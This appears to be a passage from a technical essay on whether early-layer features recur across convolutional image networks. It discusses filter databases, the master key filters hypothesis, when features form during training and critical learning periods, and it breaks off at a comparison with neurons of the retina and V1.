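The size and spacing of the first filters affect what a network can detect. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, while InceptionV1's are 7 pixels wide and move 2. Yosinski and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus got better results in 2013 by changing AlexNet's values to 7 and 2. The stride matters because a layer that samples every 4 pixels can't unambiguously record how a pattern with a wavelength below 8 pixels continues from one position to the next. Stripes with a wavelength of 5.66 pixels advance by 254° between samples, which looks the same as moving back by 106°. With a stride of 2, they advance by 127°, which is unambiguous. Units that join fine edge segments into lines may therefore be less precise in a network with a large stride. VGG's first filters are only 3 pixels wide, so researchers have to look for Gabor-like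 families in its later layers.

Normalisation seems to affect how clean a family's filters are more than whether the family exists. TF-Slim, a later software library, includes a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, whose first-layer filters are cleaner than the original's. This fits the weak-signal explanation of the original's messy filters. However, the two versions were trained separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

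Training on different photographs has had modest effects as long as the photographs were large and varied. An AlexNet trained on Places365, for example, seemed to have a less complete set of high-low frequency detectors. Yosinski and colleagues tested transfer between ImageNet's man-made and natural objects, which is harder than transfer between random halves of the dataset. Accuracy fell by 25 per cent when they transferred all but the last layer, compared with 8 per cent for random halves, and the gap widened as they copied more layers. Later layers thus depended more on the subject matter than early ones did. CIFAR-10's small photographs differ more from ImageNet's, and some networks trained on them have patches of opposed colours instead of oriented filters.

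The training objective can change even the first layer. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that Gabor filters and colour blobs are so common that researchers who get anything else on natural images suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. Yet most first-layer filters in the AlexNet that Caron and colleagues trained by clustering captured only colour. Self-supervision doesn't always do this, since *Rosetta Neurons* found shared contour and colour units in networks trained without labels. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training produced smoother first-layer filters, but smoothness alone doesn't show which families grew or shrank.

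For vision transformers, it is fairer to compare the subspace spanned by the first-layer filters with that spanned by conv2d0's filters than to look for individual Gabor filters. A vision transformer's first layer applies its filters to non-overlapping square patches, much like a convolution whose stride equals its filter width, but it usually lacks a ReLU, which would favour recognisable filters over mixtures of them.

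### Shared photographs and knowing what to look for

Many of the networks in these studies trained on the same photographs, from ImageNet. They include all four AlexNets in *Convergent Learning*, six of the nine models listed in *Rosetta Neurons*, and the 19 architectures that Chen and Bonner compared. Chen and Bonner's 20 copies of one network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet. Agreement among these networks could reflect ImageNet's many dogs, or the way people frame and focus photographs, as much as anything general about vision. Fur detectors might well disappear in networks trained on other data. Edge and curve detectors would probably remain, but networks trained on satellite images, medical scans or drawings would test this better than another ImageNet classifier.

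Someone who already knows the families is also likely to find them. A person looking for curve detectors will examine curved visualisations closely and pass over the rest, and has little reason to publish searches that failed. To reduce this bias, one person could mix visualisations from the new network with others from untrained networks, and a second person could sort them by written criteria without knowing which are which. The proportion of untrained units assigned to a family would give the rate of false matches.

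Even a careful search for the catalogue's families in another network, such as ResNet-50, would miss any family that InceptionV1 lacks. To find those, someone would have to sort ResNet-50's early units without consulting the catalogue, then look for the resulting families in InceptionV1. The share of families matched in both directions would measure universality much better than the number of networks in which people have recognised a curve detector.

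## Comparing learned filters in bulk across hundreds of models

Sorting one network's early units by hand could take weeks, but a program can compare the weights of hundreds of networks at once. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected the 3×3 filters of 647 publicly available networks, a total of 1,464,797,156 filters from 21,436 layers. The networks cover 11 tasks and 71 training sets, although 355 of them are ImageNet classifiers.

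Gavrikov and Keuper call the 3×3 grid of weights that connects one input channel to one unit a filter. A unit in InceptionV1's conv2d2 takes in 64 channels, so it has 64 of these grids, and the whole layer has 12,288. Calling them slices avoids confusion with a unit's complete filter.

### Turning slices into a distance

The first step removes differences in strength by dividing each slice by its largest absolute weight. A weak edge slice with rows (−0.1, 0, 0.1), (−0.2, 0, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1) becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5), (−1, 0, 1) and (−0.5, 0, 0.5). An edge slice ten times as strong gives the same result.

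PCA then finds nine components, each a 3×3 pattern. Nine coefficients, one per component, describe any slice exactly. Suppose the average slice is zero and one component is a plain left–right difference, with (−1, 0, 1)/√6 in every row. Multiplying the example slice by this component entry by entry and adding the products gives a coefficient of 4/√6, or 1.63. Its square, 2.67, is 89 per cent of the slice's total squared weight of 3, so this one component describes most of the slice.

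To compare two sets of slices, the program makes a histogram of each coefficient in each set. The distance, or shift, between the sets is

D = Σ_i a_i Σ_x [P_i(x) − Q_i(x)] · log[P_i(x) / Q_i(x)]

P_i(x) and Q_i(x) are the shares of the two sets that fall in bin x for component i, and a_i is the share of variance that the component explains. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q plus the divergence from Q to P, so the order of the sets doesn't matter. Gavrikov and Keuper used 70 bins of equal width and gave every bin a small minimum value to avoid dividing by zero. An invented example with three bins, two components and natural logarithms gives D = 0.316:

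| Component | Variance share | First set | Second set | Divergence | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.039 |

Because D treats each component separately, it can miss differences in orientation. Suppose component 1 is a left–right difference and component 2 an up–down difference. In one network, half the slices have coefficients (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), so they all detect edges along one diagonal. In another, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1), so they all detect edges along the other diagonal. Each component has the same histogram in both networks, so D is zero.

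### Small shifts between tasks, images and training runs

The components looked similar in almost every group of networks. Networks for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation had similar coefficient distributions. This is weaker evidence of universality than it seems, because networks for the other tasks typically contain a classifier as their backbone. The main outliers were GAN discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones and had slices that were close to random.

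Shifts between kinds of training image were also mostly small. Networks trained on medical scans stood out, apparently because many of their layers contained near-zero slices. The plant category had only one network, so its shift could reflect that network as much as the images.

The conclusion about tasks depends somewhat on the sample. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, had applied the same measure to about 525 million slices from 391 networks. They found larger shifts between tasks than between layers at different depths, but one of the strongest outliers was super-resolution, a task with only one network in the sample.

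Gavrikov and Keuper also trained networks on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the random seed. The shift between copies of ResNet-9 stayed below 0.00053, while the shift between copies of MobileNetV2 was as high as 0.026. They suggest that MobileNetV2 has more local minima where training can settle.

Sample size may explain much of this difference. If two sets of n slices come from the same distribution and fill all 70 bins well, chance alone produces a shift of about 2 × 69/n. This is 0.02 for a standard MobileNetV2, which has only about 7,000 slices of this size, and 0.0002 for a common version of ResNet-9, which has around 700,000. Both reported shifts are not far above these values, so MobileNetV2 may be nearly as reproducible as ResNet-9. A reported shift should always come with the shift between two random halves of the same set.

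### Sparse and redundant layers

Many layers contained slices that seemed to do little. Gavrikov and Keuper define a layer's sparsity as the share of its slices in which all nine weights are close to zero. Sparsity averaged 12 per cent and exceeded 50 per cent in about a tenth of layers.

The entropy H = −Σ a_i log₁₀ a_i measures the variety of a layer's filter slices, where a_i is the share of variance explained by the i-th of the layer's own components. H is 0 if one component explains all the variance and 0.95 if all nine explain equal amounts. A value near 0 means that the slices are mostly rescaled copies of one pattern, and a value near the maximum suggests random weights that training has barely changed. The average H fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

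Networks that were larger than their task required had more sparse slices, and the entropy of their deeper layers fell close to zero. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had almost no sparse slices in their deeper layers and more varied filters throughout.

Neither sparsity nor repetition makes a unit useless, although Gavrikov and Keuper call layers with either property "degenerated". A sparse slice means only that a unit does not use one of its inputs. A unit with 60 sparse slices out of 64 depends on four inputs, which makes its circuit easier to read. Units that repeat the same spatial pattern on different channels can detect quite different things.

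### Why early layers differ although early families recur

The largest shifts between classifiers were in the first and last tenths of the network's depth. Gavrikov and Keuper take this as evidence against the usual advice to keep early layers fixed when retraining a classifier for a new task. The large shifts in early layers also seem to contradict the repeated discovery of edge and colour units there.

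However, D measures differences in the proportions of patterns, and two networks can contain the same family in different proportions. If 60 per cent of one network's slices fall in an "edge" bin and 40 per cent in a "blur" bin, and another network has the reverse, the shift for that component is 0.16 even though both networks have both patterns.

The first tenth of depth also covers different layers in different networks. In VGG it includes the filters applied directly to the pixels. In ResNet-50 those filters are 7×7, so the database leaves them out, and the earliest slices come from a later layer that combines their outputs. Early layers are also small. A first layer with 64 units and three colour channels has 192 slices, fewer than three for each of the 70 bins, so chance differences could be large. Neither factor explains the shifts in the last layers, which usually have many more slices.

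The database excludes other filter sizes, and so leaves out most of the recognisable features of early vision. It omits the large first-layer filters, where Gabor patterns are clearest, and the same rule would exclude the 5×5 filters of the curve-related units in the original InceptionV1.

Treating channels separately also hides colour. A filter that detects orange on the left and azure on the right has weights of (2, −2) for red, (0, 0) for green and (−2, 2) for blue. After scaling, the red and blue slices are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the green one counts as sparse. Two black-and-white edge filters with opposite signs also produce only slices of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Colour filters and black-and-white filters, the two main families in a first layer, can therefore be almost indistinguishable in this kind of database. Running PCA on whole filters, such as all 147 weights of a conv2d0 unit together,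 would preserve the difference.

### Depthwise networks and the master key filters hypothesis

In some newer networks, analyzing each channel separately loses no information about the spatial filters, because a depthwise convolution applies one filter to each input channel and keeps the results separate. A 1×1 (pointwise) convolution then mixes the channels. With 96 channels in and out and 7×7 filters, an ordinary convolution needs 451,584 weights, while the depthwise and pointwise steps together need 13,920. ConvNeXt uses 7×7 depthwise filters in every block, but its first layer, which takes pixels as input, is an ordinary convolution, so studies of the depthwise filters leave it out.

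In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) describe their earlier work on clustering learned filters. A program compressed each filter to a short code and grouped similar filters. Over 95 per cent of the filters in ConvNeXt V2, and over 90 per cent in ConvNeXt, fell into groups that resembled Gaussian blurs, differences between two blurs, or their derivatives. According to Lindeberg and colleagues, the clustering covered millions of filters.

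These groups led Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues to propose, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, that sets of general-purpose filters exist for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they repeated the transfer experiment of Yosinski and colleagues. They trained ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on natural objects.

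| Depthwise filters in the new network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on natural objects | 86.9 |
| Copied from the man-made network | 86.9 |
| Copied, then shuffled between layers | 86.2 |
| Only those of the first three layers, repeated throughout | 86.9 |

Yosinski and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy from copying deep layers, but they froze each copied layer in full, including the weights that mix channels. In ConvNeXt Tiny, the 6,624 frozen depthwise filters have about 325,000 weights, roughly 1 per cent of the network's total, and the pointwise weights could still adapt. The ResNet-50 test is a fairer comparison because it froze complete convolutional layers. ResNet-50 kept 92.5 per cent of its accuracy with all 49 of these layers copied, while smaller ResNets kept much less. Modern training and greater size seem to account for some of the improvement.

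The researchers also moved filters between six smaller datasets, using a small ConvNeXt. On photographs of pets, the network reached an accuracy of 52.4 per cent when it reused filters it had learned from the same photographs. Filters from photographs of food raised this by 9.5 points, and filters from sketches raised it by 11.5. Even filters from a different architecture, HorNet, trained on food, raised it by 3.1 points.

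Filters from larger training sets generally worked better, no matter how different the images were. The pattern is uneven, though. ImageNet has far more photographs than the food or sketch collections, but its filters raised accuracy on pets by only 3.6 points.

Copying and freezing the pointwise weights usually lowered accuracy. On the food dataset, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent, even though the weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. Separating weights that had adapted to each other can also lower accuracy, so Babaiee and colleagues do not take the drop as proof that pointwise weights are specialised.

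### Reducing thousands of filters to eight

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* narrows the hypothesis to eight filters. An autoencoder compressed every 7×7 filter to one number between 0 and 1. Decoding 50 evenly spaced numbers produced 50 candidate filters. For each trained filter y, the program found the candidate x whose scaled and shifted version, ax + b, was closest to y. If x has mean zero and length one, the best a is the sum of the products x_j y_j, and the best b is the mean of y.

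Babaiee and colleagues removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy fell little until only about eight were left. They then repeated the search with the ten best candidates and four close variants of each. This search produced eight filters, which fall into four groups. The table shows the weights from each filter's centre row, and its last column gives the number of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's filters that Lindeberg and colleagues matched to each group.

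| Filters | Central row of one example | Idealised version | Filters matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.00, 0.04, −0.06, −0.46, 0.85, 0.13, 0.07 | Difference between adjacent positions after a slight blur | 674 |
| 5–6 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.54, −0.03, −0.53, −0.20, −0.22 | Difference across the centre after a wider blur | 859 |
| 7 | −0.01, −0.03, −0.01, 0.98, −0.02, −0.04, −0.02 | Sharpening | 915 |
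| 8 | −0.02, −0.04, 0.16, 0.92, 0.15, −0.04, −0.02 | Slight blur | 4,176 |

About three quarters of the network's filters match filter 7 or 8, both of which mainly pass on the value at their own position. The fit is also more flexible than a choice among eight filters, because the shift b is added to all 49 weights and so lets every fitted filter include a uniform average over the whole patch.

Lindeberg and colleagues modelled the eight filters as discrete versions of the Gaussian derivatives that scale-space axioms favour. In the discrete blur, the weight n pixels from the centre is e^(−s) I_n(s), where s is the variance and I_n is a modified Bessel function. For a standard deviation of 0.6 pixels, typical of filter 8, the weights at distances of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.72, 0.13 and 0.01. The choice of formula matters at such a small scale, because sampling the ordinary Gaussian would raise the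 adjacent pixel's weight from 18 to 25 per cent of the centre's.

They and Babaiee and colleagues tested the filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet. In one test, they replaced the filters of a trained network and changed nothing else. In the other, they froze the filters and trained the remaining weights.

| Filters | Accuracy after replacement alone (%) | Accuracy after training the other weights (%) |
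|---|---|---|
| Originally learned | 83.0 (no replacement) | 82.8 (filters also trained) |
| Eight extracted | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Eight idealised | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Eight random | 0.1 | – |

The idealised filters are 11 points less accurate than the extracted ones in a finished network, but only about 0.15 points less accurate once the other weights can adapt. Letting the network adjust each idealised filter's width raised accuracy by only another 0.06 points, so the exact shapes evidently matter little after retraining.

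However, the frozen networks still relied on information from ordinary training. Lindeberg and colleagues used pretrained values for the other weights and chose the filter type at each position by examining a fully trained network. The near-zero accuracy of random filters is also weak evidence about whether a network could learn to use them. Ten evenly spaced candidates from the same autoencoder resembled learned filters but scored only 1.0 per cent, so a finished network can fail badly even with plausible replacements.

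The eight filters helped most on small datasets. With about 3,700 training photographs of pets, they raised a small ConvNeXt's accuracy from 36.3 to 66.4 per cent, compared with 56.0 for frozen filters from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, they lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 96.9 to 96.3 per cent. Fixed filters probably help when there are too few photographs to learn good ones.

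### What the mixing weights have to do

None of the eight filters is diagonal, yet early units in InceptionV1 detect edges at many angles. The pointwise weights can supply the missing orientations. An edge filter for any angle φ is cos φ times the horizontal derivative plus sin φ times the vertical one. At 30°, that is 0.87 of one and 0.5 of the other. Lines can come from subtracting two adjacent differences:

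[h(1) − h(0)] − [h(0) − h(−1)] = h(1) − 2h(0) + h(−1)

The result responds to a bright or dark line but not to a steady gradient. This works only for horizontal and vertical lines, because lines at other angles also require a mixed derivative that the set lacks. Lindeberg and colleagues suggest adding this derivative as a ninth filter. They also note that each depthwise filter acts on a different channel, so combining the outputs is the same as combining the filters only where the channels carry the same signal.

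The pointwise weights also determine which colours or earlier features a unit combines. A line detector and a curve detector could use the same spatial filters and differ only in their pointwise weights. Eight spatial filters therefore do not imply eight unit families, and the differences between the catalogue's families would lie mostly in the pointwise layer.

If mixing can do so much, the fixed filters may not need to resemble learned ones at all. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) explores this possibility by studying learning with random convolutions. This could work because weighted sums of arbitrary filters can produce useful ones. For example, given two arbitrary filters for a pair of pixels, (1, 2) and (3, 1), adding 0.8 times the first to −0.6 times the second gives (−1, 1), an edge detector. Similarly, nine random 3×3 filters can almost always be combined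 to produce any 3×3 filter, provided that they all act on the same channel and no ReLU comes before the mixing. Gavrikov and Keuper's database paper cites earlier work by Tayyab and Mahalanobis (2019) that replaced learned filters with a fixed set combined by 1×1 convolutions.

A complete set of 7×7 filters needs 49 members, so it is notable that eight well-chosen filters work nearly as well. But high accuracy with frozen filters alone does not show that vision depends on those eight shapes. A fair test would train the same network with eight random filters, then again with a different random filter in every channel, using the same starting weights and training schedule as for the master key filters.

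## Following early features as they form during training

The filters compared so far came from fully trained networks. To find out when an edge or curve detector forms, a researcher has to save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. Each update to the weights uses one batch of images, and one pass through all the training images is an epoch. Most evidence suggests that early layers settle before later ones, but estimates of when they settle depend on the measure used.

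### Choosing checkpoints and a measure

Checkpoints should be closest together at the start of training. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a modified AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in batches of 128, which is about 10,000 updates per epoch. The earliest features they show are from epoch 1, so they could have missed changes that happened over thousands of updates. Saving after 1, 2, 4, 8 updates and so on would cover their whole 70-epoch run with 22 checkpoints, including the random start and the finished network.

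A unit keeps the same index throughout a training run, so researchers can follow it without the matching needed to compare units across networks. They can date a feature's formation to the first checkpoint at which the unit's score passes a threshold and stays above it. The threshold should be based on scores before training, because some random filters look oriented by chance. A reasonable choice is the score that only 5 per cent of the layer's units exceed at that point.

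| Measure | What it dates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor fit | The shape of a first-layer filter | Random filters can fit fairly well |
| Similarity to the final layer | The layer's subspace | Does not identify individual units |
| Tuning curve | A unit's response to its family's pattern | Can change because earlier layers changed |
| Accuracy after freezing the layer | When the layer needs no more training | A layer that has stopped learning too early also passes |

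An invented filter with three weights shows how far two measures can disagree:

| Checkpoint | Weights | Cosine similarity to final filter | Distance from final filter, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) | −0.38 | 1.06 |
| Update 500 | (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Update 2,000 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| End | (−2, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 |

The filter's shape has formed by update 500, although its distance from the final weights has only halved by update 2,000. Shape is the better measure for a catalogue, because doubling all of a unit's weights doesn't change which pattern it prefers.

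### Evidence that early layers settle first

Zeiler and Fergus chose units at random from each layer and looked at them after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs. For each unit, they took the training image that excited it most and projected the response back to the pixels to show which parts of the image caused it. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They judged this by eye from a single image per unit, and a unit's picture could change suddenly when a different training image became its strongest example. The method is therefore too coarse to show when a particular family of units formed.

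Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used a score instead of visual judgement. They recorded a layer's responses to a set of images at two points in training and kept the directions that explained 99 per cent of the variation in each set of responses. They then found the weighted sums of the two sets of directions that correlated best, and averaged the correlations to get the score. In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input generally reached their final state first, though the very top layers were an exception to the pattern.

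SVCCA compares subspaces, so it can give a high score before any recognisable unit exists. For example, a first layer with 3×3 filters over three colours has 27 weights per unit, and almost any set of 27 or more random filters spans every weighted sum of those inputs. If the final filters do too, the random and final layers would score 1 before the ReLU, apart from the effect of the 99 per cent cut-off. A first layer's early similarity to its final state is therefore informative only when compared with its similarity at the random start.

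Raghu and colleagues also tested whether early layers could stop training before the rest of the network. They froze layers one after another at evenly spaced times, so in a ten-layer network trained for 100 epochs, the first layer would stop after 10 epochs and the fifth after 50. Averaged over ten runs, this saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. Because they fixed the schedule in advance, the result shows that the early layers had trained enough by the time they were frozen, but it doesn't show when they first reached that point.

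In *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) likewise found that shallower layers tend to converge faster than deeper ones. They attribute this to flatter minima, meaning the loss changes less when a shallow layer's weights move away from their best values. This makes the gradients more stable from one update to the next, so each update moves the weights more reliably toward those values.

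Other measures give a different order. *LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training* divides each change in the training loss among the weights responsible for it. By this measure, the layers learn in step, and their learning often peaks on the same updates. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that lower layers move first early in training, but that the top layers are the first to compress (discard information about the input). These results are compatible with the SVCCA finding, since the first layer can be close to its final subspace while small adjustments to it still reduce the loss on the same updates as changes to other layers.

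### Finished or starved of gradient

A layer may stop changing because its weights are already good, or because too little of the training signal reaches it. The signal passes backwards through every later layer, so if each of ten layers halved it, only about a thousandth would reach the first. This weakening, called the vanishing gradient, is the basis for the traditional view that early layers learn slowly. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) contrasts that view with the finding of Chen and colleagues, and *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes the question as unresolved.

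Freezing a layer can't show whether it has finished learning or is starved, meaning its updates are too small for it to learn much. A starved layer barely changes, so freezing it has almost no effect on accuracy. A better test is to let the layer settle, then multiply its learning rate (which scales the size of its updates) by ten while keeping the other layers' rates the same. If the layer had finished learning, its filters should keep roughly the same shapes, but if it was starved, they should sharpen and accuracy should rise.

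Whether starvation is the explanation probably depends on normalisation. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) proves that in networks with normalisation layers and a constant learning rate, the layers' effective learning rates become equal over time, even if their gradients start out very different. Starvation is therefore a less likely explanation in these networks than in InceptionV1, which has no batch normalisation.

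### The first few thousand updates

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, examined the start of training much more closely than Zeiler and Fergus did. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs of about 400 updates each, with five random starts, and tracked the first ten epochs in detail.

| Point in training | State of the network |
|---|---|
| First 10 updates | Very large gradients; many weights change sign |
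| 200 updates | Gradients at their smallest |
| 400 updates (1 epoch) | Accuracy of 55% |
| 500 updates | Gradients stable |
| 2,000 updates (5 epochs) | Accuracy close to 80% |
| End of training | Accuracy of 91.5% |

The researchers used pruning to find out which early changes mattered. They trained the network fully, removed the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values at an earlier update, and repeated the process. Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or 16.8 per cent, of the weights. When the researchers reset the weights to their values at update 500 or later, these small networks could match the full network's accuracy. Resetting to values from after update 2,000 gave essentially no further benefit.

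The exact arrangement of the weights already mattered by update 500. Shuffling them within each layer made the pruned network no better than if training had restarted from the original random values. Shuffling within individual filters did slightly less harm, but it also changed the weights less. These results fit the idea that filters have begun to take shape by then, but Frankle and colleagues measured the network as a whole, so they don't show which filters had formed or what those filters detected.

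They also asked what kind of training the network needs in this phase. Forty epochs of predicting how far an image had been rotated, without any class labels, prepared the network about as well as 500 updates (1.25 epochs) of ordinary training. Labels thus make the process about 32 times faster but aren't essential. Training on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no benefit. The early changes therefore depend largely on the images, as one would expect if they consist mainly of general features such as edges, though the rotation task could also teach something about objects.

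Gavrikov and Keuper saved a ResNet-9 every ten epochs while training it on CIFAR-10, and described its 3×3 filter slices with the same principal components they used for finished networks. At random initialization, the coefficients of every component were roughly Gaussian. During training, the spread of the coefficients stayed about the same for the main components but shrank for the minor ones, so the slices consisted increasingly of a few common patterns.

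Checkpoints ten epochs apart are too infrequent to show when early features form. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, ten epochs covered 4,000 updates, and most of the useful early changes had happened well before then. The series also pools all the layers, and the first layer has so few of the slices that it could change completely without visibly affecting the distributions. Plotting each layer separately and adding checkpoints in the first epoch would make the series much more useful.

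### Blurred images and critical periods

A network's early training can have permanent effects. In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input causes lasting damage. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in a convolutional network by imitating a cataract. They shrank CIFAR-10 photographs from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels, enlarged them again, and trained the network on the blurred results. After a set number of epochs, they switched to the original photographs and trained for 160 more.

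If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. Its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images, even though both trained on sharp images for the same number of epochs. When the researchers instead blurred the images for a 40-epoch window at different points in training, windows starting around epoch 30 did the most harm, and later ones had little or no effect.

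The falling learning rate does not by itself explain the critical period, because networks trained with a constant rate also had one, though it was longer. The falling rate dropped by 3 per cent each epoch, reaching 16 per cent of its starting value by epoch 60, which could have left the network unable to learn fast enough once the images became sharp. Vanishing gradients are also an unlikely cause, since the period was sharper in a ResNet, whose shortcut connections help gradients reach the early layers.

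The lasting damage also depended on the type of disturbance. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting harm. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and fine textures, so most early units remain useful, and permuted labels mainly require changes to the last layer. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Noise contains no information about photographs, so the network doesn't learn to classify them without fine detail, as it does from blurred images.

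To locate the damage, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of each layer:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇_w log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to label y for image x, with y drawn from the network's own predictions. The result is large when small changes to the weights w would greatly alter the output. In an ordinary network, the third to fifth layers had the most information. After long training on blurred images, the top layers had the most, and this pattern remained when the images became sharp. The lowest layers were almost unaffected.

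The middle layers have receptive fields of 7, 11 and 15 pixels, and an 8×8 image can't represent wavelengths shorter than 8 original pixels. The damage therefore seems to lie mainly in the layers that combine fine details into larger patterns, rather than in the first edge detectors. But Fisher information measures how much weights influence the output, so it can't confirm that the first-layer filters still detect the same patterns. Comparing Gabor fits for networks with and without the early blur would show whether they do.

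*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) shows that blurring part of the input early in training can have a lasting effect on individual units. The experimenters split each CIFAR-10 image into left and right halves, sent them through separate pathways, and blurred only the right half at first. Even when the blur was brief and was followed by 180 epochs with both halves sharp, the units encoded information only about the left half. Deeper networks showed more lasting damage.

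These results can be reconciled with the apparently conflicting finding by Frankle and colleagues that 40 epochs of training on equally blurred images prepared a network for pruning as well as 500 ordinary updates did. Training on blurred images can leave a network better prepared than random initialization does, but less well prepared than training on sharp images does. Five hundred updates is also little training to match, and 40 epochs is at the lower end of the range in which Achille and colleagues found lasting harm.

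A critical period measures how long a network can still reorganise itself. The network may still be able to do so long after the affected features first appear, so the period also can't be used to date them. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists "early phases" on CIFAR images that last 10 to 20, 40 to 60 or 25 to 100 epochs, depending on the effect each study measured. Saying that a feature forms "early in training" is therefore of little use without stating what was measured and the number of updates.

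### Why early features might form first

One explanation is that networks learn the simplest regularities in their data first. For a linear model trained on squared error, the rate is easy to calculate. If λ is the variance of the images along one principal component and η is the learning rate, each update multiplies the remaining error along that component by 1 − ηλ. In photographs, the principal components are waves, and their variance falls roughly with the square of their frequency. With η = 0.1 and a variance of 1 for the lowest frequency, the error takes this long to halve:

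| Relative frequency | Variance | Updates to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 111 |

Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) prove a similar result for wide networks with several linear layers and report that the same bias affects the order in which non-linear networks learn, mostly early in training. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) helps explain why a linear calculation is relevant by proving that, under certain conditions on the data and the network's width, a two-layer network makes almost the same predictions as a linear model early in training.

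A linear model fitted by squared error uses only averages and covariances, which favour waves that cover the whole patch. First-layer filters might therefore begin as broad waves and become localised later. Ricci and colleagues found rough early Gabor prototypes in AlexNet, which is compatible with this. A more direct test would use the inverse participation ratio to measure how localised the filters are at each checkpoint.

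Rahaman and colleagues described a related tendency, called spectral bias, in which networks learn low-frequency functions first. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the output changes as the input changes, not how fine the pattern in the image is. A Gabor filter for very fine stripes is still a simple weighted sum of pixels before its ReLU, so spectral bias alone is no reason to expect it to form later than a filter for coarse stripes. Chen and colleagues found that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function and deeper layers the high-frequency ones, but this too concerns frequency in the function rather than in the image. Training on whitened images, in which every spatial frequency has equal variance, would help separate the effect of spectral bias from that of the photographs' statistics. If coarse filters no longer formed before fine ones, those statistics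 would be the likely cause of the original order.

Another explanation is that later layers can't settle until their inputs do. If one of the filters feeding a complex Gabor unit turns by 45 degrees, the weight that was useful before now mixes in the wrong edge. Freezing layers from the bottom up works, which fits this account because each frozen layer gives the next one fixed inputs. But the very top layers settle early in SVCCA, so the order isn't strict.

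### Dating the later families

None of these experiments shows when the high-low frequency detectors, the boundary detectors or the curve detectors form. They track whole layers, randomly chosen units or pooled filter slices. Ricci and colleagues come closest to showing when a family of units forms, but only for Gabor filters in the first layer.

The tests for the later families already exist, so the main task is to retrain InceptionV1, save frequent checkpoints, and run the tests on each one. If circuits form from the bottom up, the fine and coarse texture units of conv2d2 should pass their tests before the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a do, and those should pass before the boundary detectors of mixed3b respond to changes in frequency. If the layers develop together, all three families should improve over the same training updates.

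Tuning curves alone would not show whether a detector appeared late because its own weights formed late or because its inputs did. To find out, one could attach mixed3a from an earlier checkpoint to the early layers of the finished network. If its high-low frequency detectors then worked, their weights had already formed and only their inputs were missing. If they didn't, the weights might not have formed yet, or they might have suited earlier versions of the inputs. Repeating the test with early layers from neighbouring checkpoints would help distinguish these two cases. The experiment should use several random starts, because the order in which two families form in a single run could be a coincidence.

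## Comparing early units with neurons of the retina, V1 and V2

Neuroscientists described edge and colour detectors in animals decades before anyone trained a deep image classifier. Several of the catalogue's family names, such as complex Gabor and colour centre-surround, are based on those descriptions. Units and neurons could resemble each other because they receive similar images or work under similar limits. They could also seem alike only because the comparison is too loose to tell different systems apart.

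### From the retina to V2

The retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, send signals along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. The LGN passes them to the primary visual cortex (V1), which supplies much of the input to the next area, V2.

Many cells in the retina and LGN have centre-surround receptive fields. Light in a small central spot excites the cell and light in the ring around it inhibits it, or the reverse. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in V1 that respond to oriented edges. They called a neuron simple if its response depends closely on the edge's position and complex if its response changes little when the edge shifts.

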